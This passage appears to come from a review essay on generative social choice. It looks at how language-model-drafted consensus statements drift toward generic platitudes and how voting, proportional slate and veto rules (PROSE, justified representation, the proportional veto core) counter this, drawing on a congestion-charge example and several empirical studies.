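| One model writes one statement (the baseline) | 50%, 50% | 1.8, 1.4 |
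| One model writes one statement, with instructions to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

These results suggest that how the statements were drafted mattered more than how the votes were counted. Replacing Schulze with Bradley–Terry changed little, while telling a single model to be specific roughly doubled its actionability score. Although the voting agents had instructions to rank vague statements low, the winning statements scored close to level 2, which describes a general direction without specifics.

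Low and colleagues conclude that making a statement actionable means giving up some representativeness. They reason that a statement acceptable to every agent has to stay close to what all the agents share, which tends to make it generic. GPT's judgments support this, but Claude preferred the specific statement to the baseline 87% of the time, almost as often as it preferred the site's winner. The size of the trade-off therefore depends heavily on which model is judging, and no people rated the statements.

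The site's data also indicate roughly how similar machine-written texts are. Low and colleagues compared opinions within each discussion using cosine similarity, where 1 means a language model represents two texts in the same way. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents hosted elsewhere, which probably used a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar, at 0.747.

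These figures probably understate how similar repeated drafts from one generator are, because each opinion was supposed to represent a different person. They are also uncertain because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and the people who took the time for one may have had more distinctive views.

More variety among the candidate statements did not produce better winners in the site's experiments. Variety helps voters find a good compromise only if the pool contains one. Telling agents to start from their own user's viewpoint made the pool two to three times as diverse as the site's usual instructions did, but as the table shows, the winner from that pool represented the agents less well and was no more actionable.

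### Choosing one word at a time

Blair and Larson's token-by-token system lets the group's preferences influence the writing itself. It scores a whole text for each participant by multiplying the probabilities that a language model would give each token when expressing that participant's opinion. The system aims to make the lowest score in the group as high as possible.

A simplified example with two residents shows why searching ahead matters. After "the city should", suppose the word "charge" has a probability of 0.5 for a supporter of the congestion charge and 0.02 for an opponent, while "consider" has a probability of 0.1 for both. A system that scores each option by the lower of the two probabilities and looks only one word ahead picks "consider", which scores 0.1 against 0.02. Now suppose "temporarily" follows "charge" with a probability of 0.3 for the supporter and 0.6 for the opponent,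 and "options" follows "consider" with a probability of 0.1 for both. "Charge temporarily" then scores 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 and "consider options" scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so looking two words ahead favours the more definite text.

Blair and Larson also design a version that chooses a statement by lottery, with the odds set to maximise the product of the participants' expected scores. This guarantees that no group can use its share of the probability, such as 40% for four people out of ten, to make one member better off without making another member worse off.

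The guarantee covers only the statements that the system considers, and considering every possible text would take too long. Blair and Larson prove that the loss from restricting the list can be arbitrarily large. Suppose two people both value one statement at 0.9 and another at 0.1. If the system leaves out the first, the product of their scores falls from 0.81 to 0.01, although the lottery over the remaining statement still counts as fair. The system's method of shortening the list therefore carries the same agenda power as drafting the statements.

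For single statements, Blair and Larson report the perplexity for the participant each statement suits worst. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, so lower is better. On three questions from the Habermas Machine's data, beam search averaged 2.87, looking a few tokens ahead averaged 4.18, and picking the best of four complete drafts averaged 6.35. The original Habermas Machine's statements averaged 15.69, but a different language model wrote them, which may explain part of the gap.

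Beam search no longer performed best in a second test on five other questions. When the model that had written the statements also measured their perplexity, beam search averaged 7.84, slightly worse than the 7.43 for the best of 50 complete drafts. When a different model measured perplexity, beam search averaged 10.16, and even the best of five drafts did better, at 7.67. Some of its earlier success may therefore have come from fitting the text to one particular model.

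The objective may also reward inoffensive text. A stock phrase such as "we must work together" is fairly predictable whatever a participant believes, so it can score well for everyone without expressing anybody's view. Blair and Larson avoid this problem in a separate test of whether the model responds to a person's profile, where they compare each word's probability with and without the profile. In that test, a profile mentioning the morning mainly affects the choice between "pancakes" and "spaghetti". But their search uses the plain probabilities, so generic phrases can still score well.

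An example with 41 participants from Bowling Green, Kentucky, fits this concern. Beam search had the best score, 3.29 (lower is better), for a statement that called for affordable housing, better public transport and an inclusive community. A version of the Habermas Machine scored 14.08 for a statement that included traffic cameras and renters' rights. This was a single run, and the two statements differed in other ways.

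A statement with a good score is not always bland, however, and people would not always agree with it. Beam search also had the best average score on the question about a golden age of democracy, but its sample statement, that we are not living in one, contradicted two of the five participants.

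## Can a proportional slate be filled with generic statements?

Each statement on a slate can represent part of the group, so a drafter has less reason to leave out divisive points. The usual standard for deciding which parts of the group get a statement is proportional representation. If a slate has *k* statements and represents *n* people, every subgroup of about *n*/*k* people who want the same thing has a claim to one statement. With ten residents and two statements, a subgroup needs five people.

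Whether a proportionality standard keeps generic statements off the slate depends on how it measures preferences. They can easily get on with approval ballots, while ratings can keep them off in some cases.

### Representation on approval ballots

The basic condition, justified representation, requires that in any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve the same statement, at least one person approves something on the slate. Under stronger conditions, a group of at least *ℓ* × *n*/*k* people can claim *ℓ* statements.

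- Proportional justified representation applies when all the members of such a group approve the same *ℓ* statements. The slate must then contain at least *ℓ* statements that have a supporter in the group.
- Extended justified representation covers the same groups, but at least one member must personally approve *ℓ* or more statements on the slate.
- Full justified representation lets the group propose any *ℓ* statements, even if no member approves them all. If every member approves at least *m* of them, some member must approve at least *m* statements on the slate.
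- The core lets the group object if every member approves more of its *ℓ* proposed statements than of the whole slate. A slate is in the core if no group has such an objection.

A slate in the core also satisfies all the other conditions.

### Why paraphrases of a platitude pass

Suppose everyone approves a platitude P. A slate can fail justified representation only if there is a group in which nobody approves anything on the slate. If the slate includes P, no such group exists, so the slate satisfies the condition regardless of its other statements.

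If the generator supplies *k* versions of P and everyone approves them all, a slate of those versions also satisfies the stronger conditions. Each person approves all *k* statements on the slate. A group that objects can propose at most *k* statements, even if it includes everyone, so none of its members can approve more statements than they already do. The slate is therefore in the core.

The stronger conditions can exclude a more specific slate. Suppose the ten residents in the congestion charge example approve every statement they rate 5 or higher, and all rate both P ("transport should be fair to everyone") and its paraphrase P2 at 5. With a slate of B (no charge) and C (the £5 trial), every resident rates one statement at 6 or 7, but nobody approves both. Since all ten approve P and P2, extended justified representation requires at least one of them to approve two statements on the slate,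 so this slate fails. It is also outside the core, because all ten would approve two statements on a slate of P and P2 instead of one.

Fish and colleagues identify the same problem when people give ratings. In their example, a slate of two statements must represent two people. Each person has a specific statement that they value at 3 and the other values at 0, and both value two more general statements at 2 each. Extended and full justified representation add up each person's values for the statements on the slate, so the general pair gives each person 4 and the specific pair gives each person 3. The specific pair therefore fails both conditions. Fish and colleagues think it is the better slate because it reflects what is specific to each person's preferences as fully as possible.

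### One statement for each person

Fish and colleagues therefore propose balanced justified representation, which matches every person with one statement on the slate. Each statement must represent the same number of people, or as near to it as rounding allows. The slate satisfies the condition if some such matching leaves no group with a valid complaint. A group of at least *n*/*k* people has a complaint if there is a statement, on or off the slate, and a threshold *θ* such that

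- every member rates that statement at *θ* or higher, and
- every member rates their own matched statement below *θ*.

The equal shares prevent a different kind of unfairness. Suppose two thirds of a population approve one pair of statements and the other third approve another pair. Ordinary justified representation allows a slate of three that gives the larger group one statement and the smaller group two, because everybody approves something. A balanced matching rules out this slate because each statement can represent only one third of the population.

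The ratings work against platitudes. With approval ballots, a slate of *k* versions of P would also satisfy balanced justified representation, since everyone would have a statement they approve and voters couldn't express stronger support. With ratings, a group can object that P is merely acceptable. If everyone rates P at 5, a slate of its paraphrases satisfies the condition only when no statement gets more than a 5 from *n*/*k* people.

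Fish and colleagues prove that a greedy algorithm always finds a slate that satisfies their condition if the generator and the predictions of people's ratings are perfect. When *k* divides *n* evenly, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Ask the generator for the statement with the highest possible *n*/*k*-th best rating among the people who remain. For blocks of five, this means the statement with the best fifth-highest rating.
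2. Add it to the slate, match it with the *n*/*k* people who rate it highest, and remove them.
3. Repeat until the slate is full.

The proof starts with any group of at least *n*/*k* people who all rate some statement at *θ* or higher. In the first round that removes one of them, the whole group is still present, so the generator could have returned that statement. It must have returned one that did at least as well, so everyone removed in that round, including at least one member of the group, rates the returned statement at *θ* or higher.

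### Two statements for the ten residents

A slate of P and P2 now fails. Six residents, the four who support the charge and the two who prefer a trial, rate C at 6 or 7 but their matched statements at only 5. Any five of them are therefore enough for a complaint at a threshold of 6.

The greedy algorithm does better, but it still picks a platitude. In the first round, it compares the fifth-highest ratings among all ten residents and chooses C. It then removes the two residents who prefer a trial and three of the four supporters, because these five rate C highest. The fourth supporter remains with the four opponents of the charge.

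| Statement | Fifth-highest rating in round one | Fifth-highest rating in round two |
|---|---|---|
| A: a £10 charge | 3 | 1 |
| B: no charge | 2 | 1 |
| C: a £5 trial | 6 | 4 |
| P: the platitude | 5 | 5 |

Only five people remain in round two, so each statement's fifth-highest rating is its lowest. The opponents rate B 7, but the supporter rates it 1. P wins because nobody in this mixed group objects to it.

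Balanced justified representation did not require that choice, because a slate of C and B also satisfies it if the algorithm's designers match B with the four opponents and one supporter. The opponents and the two residents who prefer a trial already have their favourite statements. Only the four supporters could want something better, and they are too few for a complaint.

The specific slate, C and B, is arguably at least as good for everyone and better for opponents. Although the algorithm matches the leftover supporter with B, she can still find C on the slate, and she rates it 6. If each resident looks for the statement that suits her best, supporters find one they rate 6 on either slate, and the two residents who prefer a trial find one they rate 7. Opponents find one they rate 7 on the specific slate but only a 5 on the slate of C and P. The algorithm includes the platitude, P, because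 it can match only five of the six people who like C with that statement.

The condition is also fairly permissive, since five of the six possible pairs of the four statements satisfy it. Only B with P fails, because the six people who like C rate neither statement above 5. A proportionality guarantee can therefore rule out a slate of only platitudes without favouring the most specific of the slates it allows.

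Fish and colleagues considered a stricter condition without the common threshold, under which a group could complain whenever all its members would prefer the same alternative to their own statements. They showed that no algorithm can always satisfy this condition, using an example with six people and a slate of three in which every possible slate leaves some pair with a complaint.

### Larger slates

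Adding statements makes each block smaller, so people who share a specific view need fewer others to form one. The greedy algorithm gives the following results on the same ratings.

| Statements on the slate | People per statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | P |
| 2 | 5 | C, P |
| 5 | 2 | A, A, B, B, C |

With one statement, the algorithm looks for the highest minimum rating and elects P. With five, every resident gets a statement she rates 7. (Fish and colleagues allow a slate to repeat a statement. In practice, the generator might write two versions of A.)

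With five statements, the condition itself excludes the platitude. Any two supporters without A could complain, so at least three supporters need it, which takes two of the five places. Likewise, at least three opponents need B, which takes two more. At least one of the residents who prefer a trial needs C, which takes the last place.

A view therefore has a secure claim only if at least 1/*k* of the population holds it, which is 20% for a slate of five. Like the opponents above, people with a rarer view may end up in a mixed block, where a platitude is most likely to be chosen. A larger slate reduces that risk, but it takes longer to read and leaves more for the council to decide.

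### The generator's difficulty with large groups

The theorem assumes a generator that can find the best statement for any set of people. Language models can process only a limited amount of text, so Fish and colleagues also studied what happens when the generator handles only a few people at a time.

If the generator can read too few people's opinions at once, the slate may miss what people have in common. Suppose 100 people need a slate of five statements, and the generator can read 16 people's opinions at a time. There might be one statement that everyone likes, and also a narrower statement for each set of 16 that only they like. The generator could correctly return a narrow statement every time. Five of these would satisfy at most 80 people, and the other 20 could object that the slate omits a statement they all like. No number of further requests would guarantee that the generator returns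 that statement.

Fish and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived. They prove that if people's preferences have enough structure, a random sample will very likely suffice, and the required sample size does not grow with the population.

In practice, Fish and colleagues ran into the opposite problem. When they gave GPT-4 a large set of people, the statements "tended to be milquetoast", probably because the model wrote them to satisfy everyone instead of a group with similar views. The model also didn't adequately account for how many people the statement was supposed to satisfy. A prompt they published later may have contributed, because it told the model to leave out anything on which the people fundamentally disagreed.

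The solution was to generate several statements from different sets of people and keep the one with the best predicted ratings. Some sets included everyone who remained, some were random, and some contained a random person and the people most likely to agree with that person.

Fish and colleagues compared these sources 50 times. Each time, they drew 40 people and scored each statement by its 20th-highest rating among them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Statements based on like-minded people always scored above 2.7. Those based on all 40 people were sometimes excellent but often scored between 2 and 2.8. Picking the best statement from all the sources worked better than relying on any one source. GPT-4 predicted the ratings, so the test does not show how people would have responded.

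Grouping like-minded people gives the generator fewer disagreements to reconcile, but it does not change the definition of a fair slate. If the algorithm had grouped the four opponents of the congestion charge without the leftover supporter, a generator could have written "no charge" without upsetting anyone in the group. To make the final slate, the statement would still have needed a fifth person to like it.

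### Two trials with survey participants

Fish and colleagues first tried the whole process on chatbot personalization, which means adapting a chatbot's answers to the user. In November 2023, they surveyed 100 US residents, chosen to reflect the population's age, gender and race. Participants described their views in their own words and rated six example statements. The algorithm then produced a slate of five statements, each with a rule, a reason for it and an example.

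Another 100 residents rated the slate. The researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement to maximize the total rating. Of the residents, 75% said their assigned statement "perfectly" captured their full opinion, and 18% said it "mostly" did. Nobody rated another statement on the slate higher than their assigned one.

The main rules in these statements, though, vary in how much they settle. One statement would let users choose whether a chatbot remembers their data, a rule that a developer could clearly follow or break. Another says developers should "prioritize user privacy and data security", and few people would openly argue for the opposite. Its example is more specific. It requires explicit consent before a chatbot collects data. A third says that chatbots should avoid false or misleading information. Fish and colleagues note that this statement takes no position on one of the survey's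 scenarios, which asked whether a chatbot should deliver distressing information more gently to a depressed user.

The model wrote the statement about prioritizing privacy from the opinions of all 60 people who remained at that point. It wrote the other four from the opinions of small sets of like-minded people. One slate is too little evidence to establish a pattern, but it fits the researchers' experience with large sets.

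The slate's emphasis reflects what people wrote. Four of the five statements concern privacy or control over data, and 72 of the original 100 participants raised at least one of these subjects unprompted. The repetition seems to come from real agreement about what matters, though people might disagree about particular rules.

High ratings are weaker evidence that the process found anything distinctive, because a statement can earn them without drawing on anything participants said. One of the six example statements, which GPT-4 wrote without seeing any participant's views, said that chatbots should always offer a way to opt out of personalization. Of the 100 people in the first survey, 49 said it perfectly captured their opinion, and only 3 said it captured their opinion poorly or not at all. Fish and colleagues caution that ratings from the two surveys are not directly comparable, because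 the first group had spent much longer thinking about the subject.

The guarantee can distinguish a specific statement from a generic one only if people's ratings do, because someone who gives her statement the highest rating can't join a complaint, however general the statement is. Three quarters of the second sample gave their statements the highest rating, so a complaint would have needed 20 of the remaining 25 people to agree on something better.

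In a later version of the study, Fish and colleagues changed the topic to abortion, on which people disagree more sharply. They told participants that an ideal summary should be concrete and actionable, include the reasoning behind their opinion, and capture all their thoughts. These instructions gave people a reason to rate generic statements lower. Of 100 new participants, 84 said their matched statement represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two ratings.

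Lower ratings for the platitude would change the congestion charge slate too. If the residents rated P at 3 because it captured so little of their view, the greedy algorithm would choose C in both rounds, and the slate would be two versions of the £5 trial. This slate is more specific than C with P, but it still leaves out what the opponents want.

The statements in the abortion slate take clear sides. Three support legal abortion as a woman's choice, one favours making it illegal in most cases, and one is more cautious and names several exceptions. These proportions are close to those in the first sample, where about 60 people preferred one of the two example statements that favoured broadly legal abortion, since three statements out of five would ideally represent 60 people.

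But the three statements in favour of legal abortion are nearly paraphrases, and people in the second sample rated them similarly. None addresses whether abortion should remain legal late in pregnancy. The statement against legal abortion allows it under "specific circumstances" without naming them, and Fish and colleagues note that the cautious statement leaves unclear whether abortion should be legal outside the cases it lists. The statements are not platitudes, since each rules out a position that many Americans hold, but they leave open some of the questions a legislator would have to answer.

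About eight people in the first sample preferred an example statement that would allow abortion in the first trimester and restrict it afterwards. They were too few to claim one of the slate's five places, so none of the five statements includes a time limit of that kind.

For comparison, Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the survey responses and asked it for five common beliefs about abortion in a single step. Its slate was more explicit about the law. One statement would keep abortion legal at all stages of pregnancy, another would restrict it after the first or second trimester, and a third would ban it in all cases. But two of the five statements opposed abortion in most or all cases, while only about 15 people in the first sample had preferred the example statement that would make it illegal. This slate gave readers a clearer range of policies but a less accurate idea of how many people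 supported each, so a slate can be proportional or specific without being both.

### A budget of words

The number of statements in a slate is a crude measure of how much people have to read, because a statement can be a sentence or a page. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) instead limit the total number of words. Everyone has an equal share of the word limit, and a group can claim a statement if its members' shares add up to at least the statement's length. The algorithm then determines how many statements to include.

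A longer statement must represent more people. If nine people out of ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, nine tenths of the text should go to the majority's view. This rule prevents a slate from making the two sides look equally common, but it doesn't restrict what the text says. The majority's share could still contain nine short paraphrases or one long paragraph that adds little to its first sentence.

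A word budget limits how many people a short platitude can represent. "Transport should be fair to everyone" has six words, so with a budget of 12 words it can represent only five of the ten residents. A slate that relied on it entirely would have to repeat it, as before.

The budget makes concise proposals easier to claim. In the congestion charge example, B ("no charge and more park-and-ride") has five words if "park-and-ride" counts as one. With a budget of 12, each resident has 1.2 words, so the four opponents have 4.8, too few to claim B. With a budget of 13, they have 5.2, which is enough. The slate of C and P then violates the condition, because all four rate B at 7 and could claim it on their own.

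Boehmer and colleagues' algorithm starts with statements that people rate at the highest level, then gradually moves to lower levels. At each level, it uses the generator to find the statement with the most supporters at various lengths. It adds a statement only if enough people support it at that level to justify its length, so longer statements need more supporters. It then removes those supporters from consideration before continuing.

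With 12 words, the residents get C and P, as they did with a fixed slate of two. With 13, the four opponents' combined share of the words is enough for B, so the algorithm selects it at the top level. It then lowers the level to 6 and adds C, which six people support and which needs the shares of only five. One supporter of C and two words are left over. The extra word replaces the platitude P with a definite position, B, but this would not have happened if B had been worded at slightly greater length.

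### When the models make mistakes

The original theorem assumed perfect answers from the generator and perfect predictions of people's ratings. Boehmer and colleagues allow for errors in both and work out how much of the guarantee survives. Suppose that

- predicted ratings may be wrong by up to *β* points,
- the generator's statement may satisfy people up to *δ* points less than intended,
- the statement has at least a fraction *γ* of the supporters that the best statement would have, and
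- the generator effectively searches only among statements up to a fraction *μ* of the permitted length.

The last assumption is needed because GPT-4o tends to write fewer words than it is allowed. With a version of the algorithm that tries every length, which takes more computation, the guarantee covers a group only if it is at least 1/(*γμ*) times the usual size and everyone in it rates the alternative at some level *θ* or higher and their own statement more than 2*β* + *δ* points below *θ*. If *γ* and *μ* are both 0.8, a group that would normally need 20 members needs 32.

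The loss of precision in ratings could matter more for platitudes, because a platitude is usually only a little worse than what people want. Suppose the predictions can be wrong by one point and everything else is perfect. For the guarantee to exclude a platitude, the gap between it and what people want must then exceed two points. Every resident rates their favourite statement 7 and P 5, a gap of exactly two, so the guarantee no longer excludes even a slate of five versions of P, though the algorithm might still avoid it.

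An error of one point is realistic. When Fish and colleagues compared GPT-4's predictions with people's ratings of chatbot rules, most predictions were within one step on a five-level scale, but some were further off. A better algorithm would not solve the problem, because Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm relying on such predictions can guarantee a gap smaller than 2*β* + *δ*. They also prove that their allowance for missed supporters is close to the best possible.

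These guarantees cover the worst case, and the algorithm did considerably better in simulations. Boehmer and colleagues created 60 artificial people with random positions on five issues. A statement could address any number of those issues, and each issue it addressed used part of the budget. Omitting an issue neither pleased nor displeased anyone, so the simulation is a simple model of how drafters avoid disagreement by leaving issues out.

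The researchers compared versions of the algorithm that could add statements omitting some issues with one that could add only statements covering all five. When the simulated models made even small errors, the version limited to complete statements produced clearly less proportional slates. Requiring complete statements to prevent vagueness can therefore reduce proportionality, since people who agree on two issues may need a statement that addresses only those two. In the simulation, however, every position a statement took was unambiguous.

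### How well PROSE represents people

Boehmer and colleagues built a working version called PROSE, short for Proportional Slate Engine. It uses GPT-4o to predict ratings and write statements, and needs only some text from each person and a word limit. Before writing a statement, it looks for people with similar opinions, because GPT-4o had trouble identifying coherent groups on its own. Its prompts and length limits also affect how specific the statements are.

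The researchers tested PROSE on three sets of 80 online drug reviews, two about birth control and one about an obesity medication, and limited each slate to 160 words. They chose reviews with varied scores because the original collections were lopsided. For example, more than 70% of the obesity reviews gave the drug a 9 or 10 out of 10. A fourth test used comments by 41 people in a Pol.is consultation on improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a limit of 164 words. A 20-word statement had to represent ten people in the drug tests and five in Bowling Green.

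PROSE was compared with four alternatives. The first was a version of PROSE that ignored length and selected five statements. The second sorted people into clusters and wrote a statement for each. The other two were slates that GPT-4o wrote in a single step, one from everyone's text and the other from only the topic and the word limit.

Each cell below gives the average rating on a scale of 1 to 6, followed by the share of sampled alternative statements that would have given some group a valid complaint.

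| Method | Birth control, even spread of scores | Birth control, extreme and middle scores | Obesity | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42, 19% | 3.87, 14% | 3.39, 10% | 3.54, 5% |
| PROSE, five statements of any length | 3.05, 31% | 3.11, 34% | 3.20, 20% | 2.76, 22% |
| Clusters | 3.14, 30% | 3.28, 23% | 3.02, 17% | 2.79, 37% |
| One step, with people's text | 2.76, 65% | 3.10, 36% | 2.75, 39% | 3.06, 13% |
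| One step, topic only | 2.58, 68% | 2.77, 41% | 3.15, 19% | 2.54, 32% |

PROSE had the best average and the fewest complaints in every test. The version that ignored length did worse even though its slates were two to three times longer, so having too few words can't be the only reason PROSE's rivals scored lower. PROSE still left some groups with valid complaints, and its averages were close to the middle of the scale.

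All the ratings came from GPT-4o, because the researchers could not ask the people who had written the reviews and comments. To avoid evaluating PROSE with the same predictions it uses, they had GPT-4o reason step by step before giving each rating, which it does not do when predicting ratings for PROSE. The two sets of ratings had a fairly low correlation, which makes the evaluation more independent but also means that GPT-4o's ratings depend considerably on how the researchers prompt it.

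Neither measure in the table captures how specific a statement is, so PROSE's advantage could come from better coverage, more specific wording or both. The obesity test gives some reason for caution. GPT-4o wrote a slate from the topic alone, without reading any of the 80 reviews, and its average score for representing the reviewers was 3.15, against 3.39 for PROSE. The difference was not quite statistically significant.

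## Can one statement protect minorities without becoming empty?

A slate can give a large enough minority its own statement, but a single statement has to serve everyone. A voting rule can still let minorities block statements they strongly object to, but it doesn't require the remaining statements to have any content.

### Support from every group

Consultation platforms usually look for common ground with a bridging score. In the simplest version, a statement's score is its lowest rate of agreement in any group. Dong and colleagues compared this version with ambiguity on Pol.is. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to YourView, an Australian policy forum that used it in 2012. Pol.is and Community Notes, the feature on X that adds context to posts, later developed their own versions. Pol.is defines the groups by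 voting patterns, while organisers on Remesh define them by demographic categories.

Suppose the organisers of the congestion charge vote treat the three camps as groups. Whatever rating they count as agreement, the compromise C (the one-year £5 trial) never scores higher than the platitude P ("transport should be fair to everyone"). If a rating of 5 or higher counts, P scores 100% and the other three statements score 0%. C fails because no opponent of the charge rates C above 4. If a neutral 4 also counts, C and P tie at 100%. If only a 6 or 7 counts, all four statements score 0%.

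A bridging score also depends on who defines the groups, and it protects a minority only if the groups match that minority. Suppose the organisers group residents by neighbourhood, and each of two neighbourhoods has two supporters, two opponents and one person who prefers a trial. With the cutoff at 5, C now scores 60% in both neighbourhoods, although no opponent agrees with it.

Community Notes fits a statistical model to the votes instead of using fixed groups. The model gives each person a position and each statement a slant along the main line of disagreement, plus an intercept that measures the support slant can't explain. In a simplified case, agreement counts as +1 and disagreement as −1, and two equal camps have positions of +1 and −1. If one camp always agrees with a statement and the other always disagrees, its slant is 1 and its intercept is 0. If everybody agrees, the slant is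 0 and the intercept is 1. If one camp always agrees and the other splits evenly, both numbers are 0.5. A high intercept therefore indicates support from both sides, but a platitude can have the highest intercept because everybody agrees with it.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya and colleagues used both scores between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, with more than 100 people who worked for peacebuilding organisations. They treated Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel as three groups. Each group held its own dialogue on Remesh before about 120 people took part in a joint one.

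As in earlier consultations on Remesh, a language model (here GPT-4) condensed widely supported answers into statements. The team picked answers that did well on either bridging score, because one wrong prediction about a small subgroup could give an answer a low score on the simpler one. The team told the model to keep participants' own wording, and representatives of each side reviewed the results.

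Participants then voted on every final statement, and the team counted only these votes, not predicted ones. For each statement, it reported the percentage who chose "agree" or "strongly agree" in the group where that percentage was lowest. Participants also ranked the statements, and the team counted the rankings using an instant runoff that gave each group equal weight.

| Addressed to | Statement, shortened | Lowest agreement in any group | Rank |
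|---|---|---|---|
| World leaders | Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% | 1 |
| World leaders | Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% | 2 |
| World leaders | International fund to prepare a comprehensive solution | 93% | 3 |
| World leaders | Include civil society in peacebuilding discussions | 94% | 4 |
| World leaders | Global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% | 5 |
| Residents | Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | 1 |
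| Residents | Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | 2 |
| Residents | Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | 3 |
| Residents | Recognise both peoples' right of self-determination | 96% | 4 |
| Residents | Regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | 5 |

Some of these statements are more specific than others. The demand for a ceasefire and the release of hostages, which would clearly be either met or not, was the clear favourite among the statements to world leaders. Few people would openly oppose human dignity, but the statement about it narrowly came first among the messages to residents. A second count gave one point for a first place, half a point for a second and a third of a point for a third. On that count, the dignity statement averaged 0.50, against 0.47 for the demand to end the occupation.

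That demand had the lowest support of the ten, but 84% is still high for a position that many people outside the group would reject. The participants had chosen to work for peace, and Konya and colleagues warn that this group does not represent the wider Israeli and Palestinian populations. A demand that would divide the public may have been fairly uncontroversial among the participants. The team also published only some of the results, so the table may not be typical of everything that passed.

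The separate dialogues show how common ground can become more abstract as it widens. The team summarised one shared vision as "independence", a label that covered Israeli Jews' call for two democratic countries that cooperate on security and the economy, a call by Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza for an independent Palestinian state, and a call by Palestinian citizens of Israel for recognition of the State of Palestine. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that such labels capture only what the statements have in common.

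Discussion also made one statement more precise. Israeli Jewish participants had said that nobody should justify the attack of October 7th. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators reviewed this, some worried that it would also forbid explaining why the attack happened. The facilitators agreed that it was unacceptable to call the attack morally right, but acceptable to analyse its causes. A vote on the original wording could have hidden this ambiguity.

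Konya and colleagues conclude that methods based only on agreement may have a natural bias towards "anodyne" statements, because people from opposed groups agree more easily on abstractions than on specific proposals. They base this judgement on experience, as they had no control group and did not measure how concrete each statement was.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

The proportional veto core protects every possible coalition of voters, so nobody has to define the groups in advance. The economist Hervé Moulin introduced it in 1981, and *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) reports that researchers have since applied it to problems such as where to build wind farms and how to manage spent nuclear fuel.

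The idea is that a coalition's power to rule out statements should match its share of the voters. A coalition can block a statement if its share of the voters, plus the share of all statements that every member prefers to that one, exceeds 100%. The core contains every statement that no coalition can block.

On the original ballots for the congestion charge, the strongest objections are as follows.

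| Statement | Coalition with the strongest case | What they all prefer | Total | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a £10 charge | Four opponents (40%) | B, C, P (75%) | 115% | Yes |
| B: no charge | Four supporters and the two who prefer a trial (60%) | A, C, P (75%) | 135% | Yes |
| C: a £5 trial | Four opponents (40%) | B, P (50%) | 90% | No |
| P: the platitude | Four supporters (40%) | A, C (50%) | 90% | No |

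The core contains C and P, so it excludes the two statements that divide residents most but keeps the platitude, P. The six residents who prefer C to P can't block P, because they make up 60% of residents and C is 25% of the list. Those shares add up to 85%, and blocking requires more than 100%.

A second rule therefore has to choose between C and P. Chooi and colleagues suggest picking the statement in the core with the highest Borda score, which would elect C by 18 points to 16. That works here, but if a platitude in the core had the highest score, it would win instead.

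### From a short list to a generator

Moulin's definition is for a fixed list of alternatives, but a language model can keep writing new statements. Chooi and colleagues therefore replace a statement's share of the list with the probability that the model writes it. If versions of a statement make up 30% of the model's output, they count as 30% of the alternatives.

The core can be empty when there are infinitely many possible statements. Suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the generator produces higher-numbered statements less and less often, and everyone prefers higher numbers. The whole group can then block any statement, because everyone prefers the next one. Chooi and colleagues avoid this by adding a tolerance, ε, so that a coalition can block a statement only if its total exceeds 100% by more than ε.

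An acceptable statement then always exists. If each of *n* voters in turn strikes out the part of the generator's remaining output they like least, up to a share of (1 − ε)/*n*, the voters together strike out 1 − ε and leave a share of ε. No coalition can block a statement that remains, because its members' vetoes would already have removed any statement it could block.

This gives a simple estimate of how many drafts a system needs. If at least a share ε of the output is acceptable, then ln(1/δ)/ε independent drafts will include an acceptable one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), that is about 3/ε drafts. Each of the Habermas Machine's simulated elections had sixteen drafts, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.19. This is a loose standard. In the congestion charge example, the opponents' case against the £10 charge exceeds 100% by 0.15, which is less than 0.19,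 so A would count as acceptable.

A batch that contains an acceptable statement is useful only if the system can identify it. Chooi and colleagues propose a short procedure.

1. Draw a batch of statements from the generator.
2. Pick a voter at random, ask which remaining statement she likes least, and remove it.
3. Repeat with another random voter until one statement is left.

With only the four congestion charge statements, three random vetoes decide the result. C wins about 50% of the time, P 34%, A 10% and B 6%. A or B can win even though the full group could block either one, because three people are too small a sample of ten. Larger batches of statements involve more voters, which makes such wins rare.

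Voters who find it hard to pick the worst of many statements can compare two at a time, carrying the one they like less into the next comparison. For a batch of 20 statements, 19 randomly chosen voters make 190 comparisons in total. The number of comparisons needed for a given ε does not grow with the population.

Reliably identifying an acceptable statement takes many more drafts than producing one. The number needed grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no procedure can do fundamentally better in the worst case. For an ε of 0.1 at 95% confidence, about 30 drafts are enough to include an acceptable statement, but identifying one takes about 10,800 drafts under the formula in their proof. Far fewer may be enough in practice.

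The proof uses a group that splits evenly between two statements. If the generator writes one of them 55% of the time, the half that prefers it can block the other statement. At 45%, the other half can block it instead. Seeing both statements takes only a few drafts, but telling 55% from 45% takes hundreds. The example also shows that the generator determines the outcome under this rule when voters are evenly divided, because the statement it writes more often wins.

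### Testing vetoes on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues compared counting rules on six topics and scored each winner by the smallest ε at which it counts as acceptable. A score of 0 means no coalition can block the winner. They also tested a veto rule that always picks from the core of the 20 voters and 20 statements it is given.

The veto rule had the best (lowest) average score on every topic, never above 0.0014. Borda came next, followed by Schulze, instant-runoff voting and plurality. Schulze, which the Habermas Machine uses, averaged between 0.0030 and 0.0108 across topics. On abortion, the veto rule's winner scored below 0.01 in 95% of trials, compared with 75% for Schulze's winner. The standard rules finished in the same order when tested on real people's rankings, including some by Habermas Machine participants.

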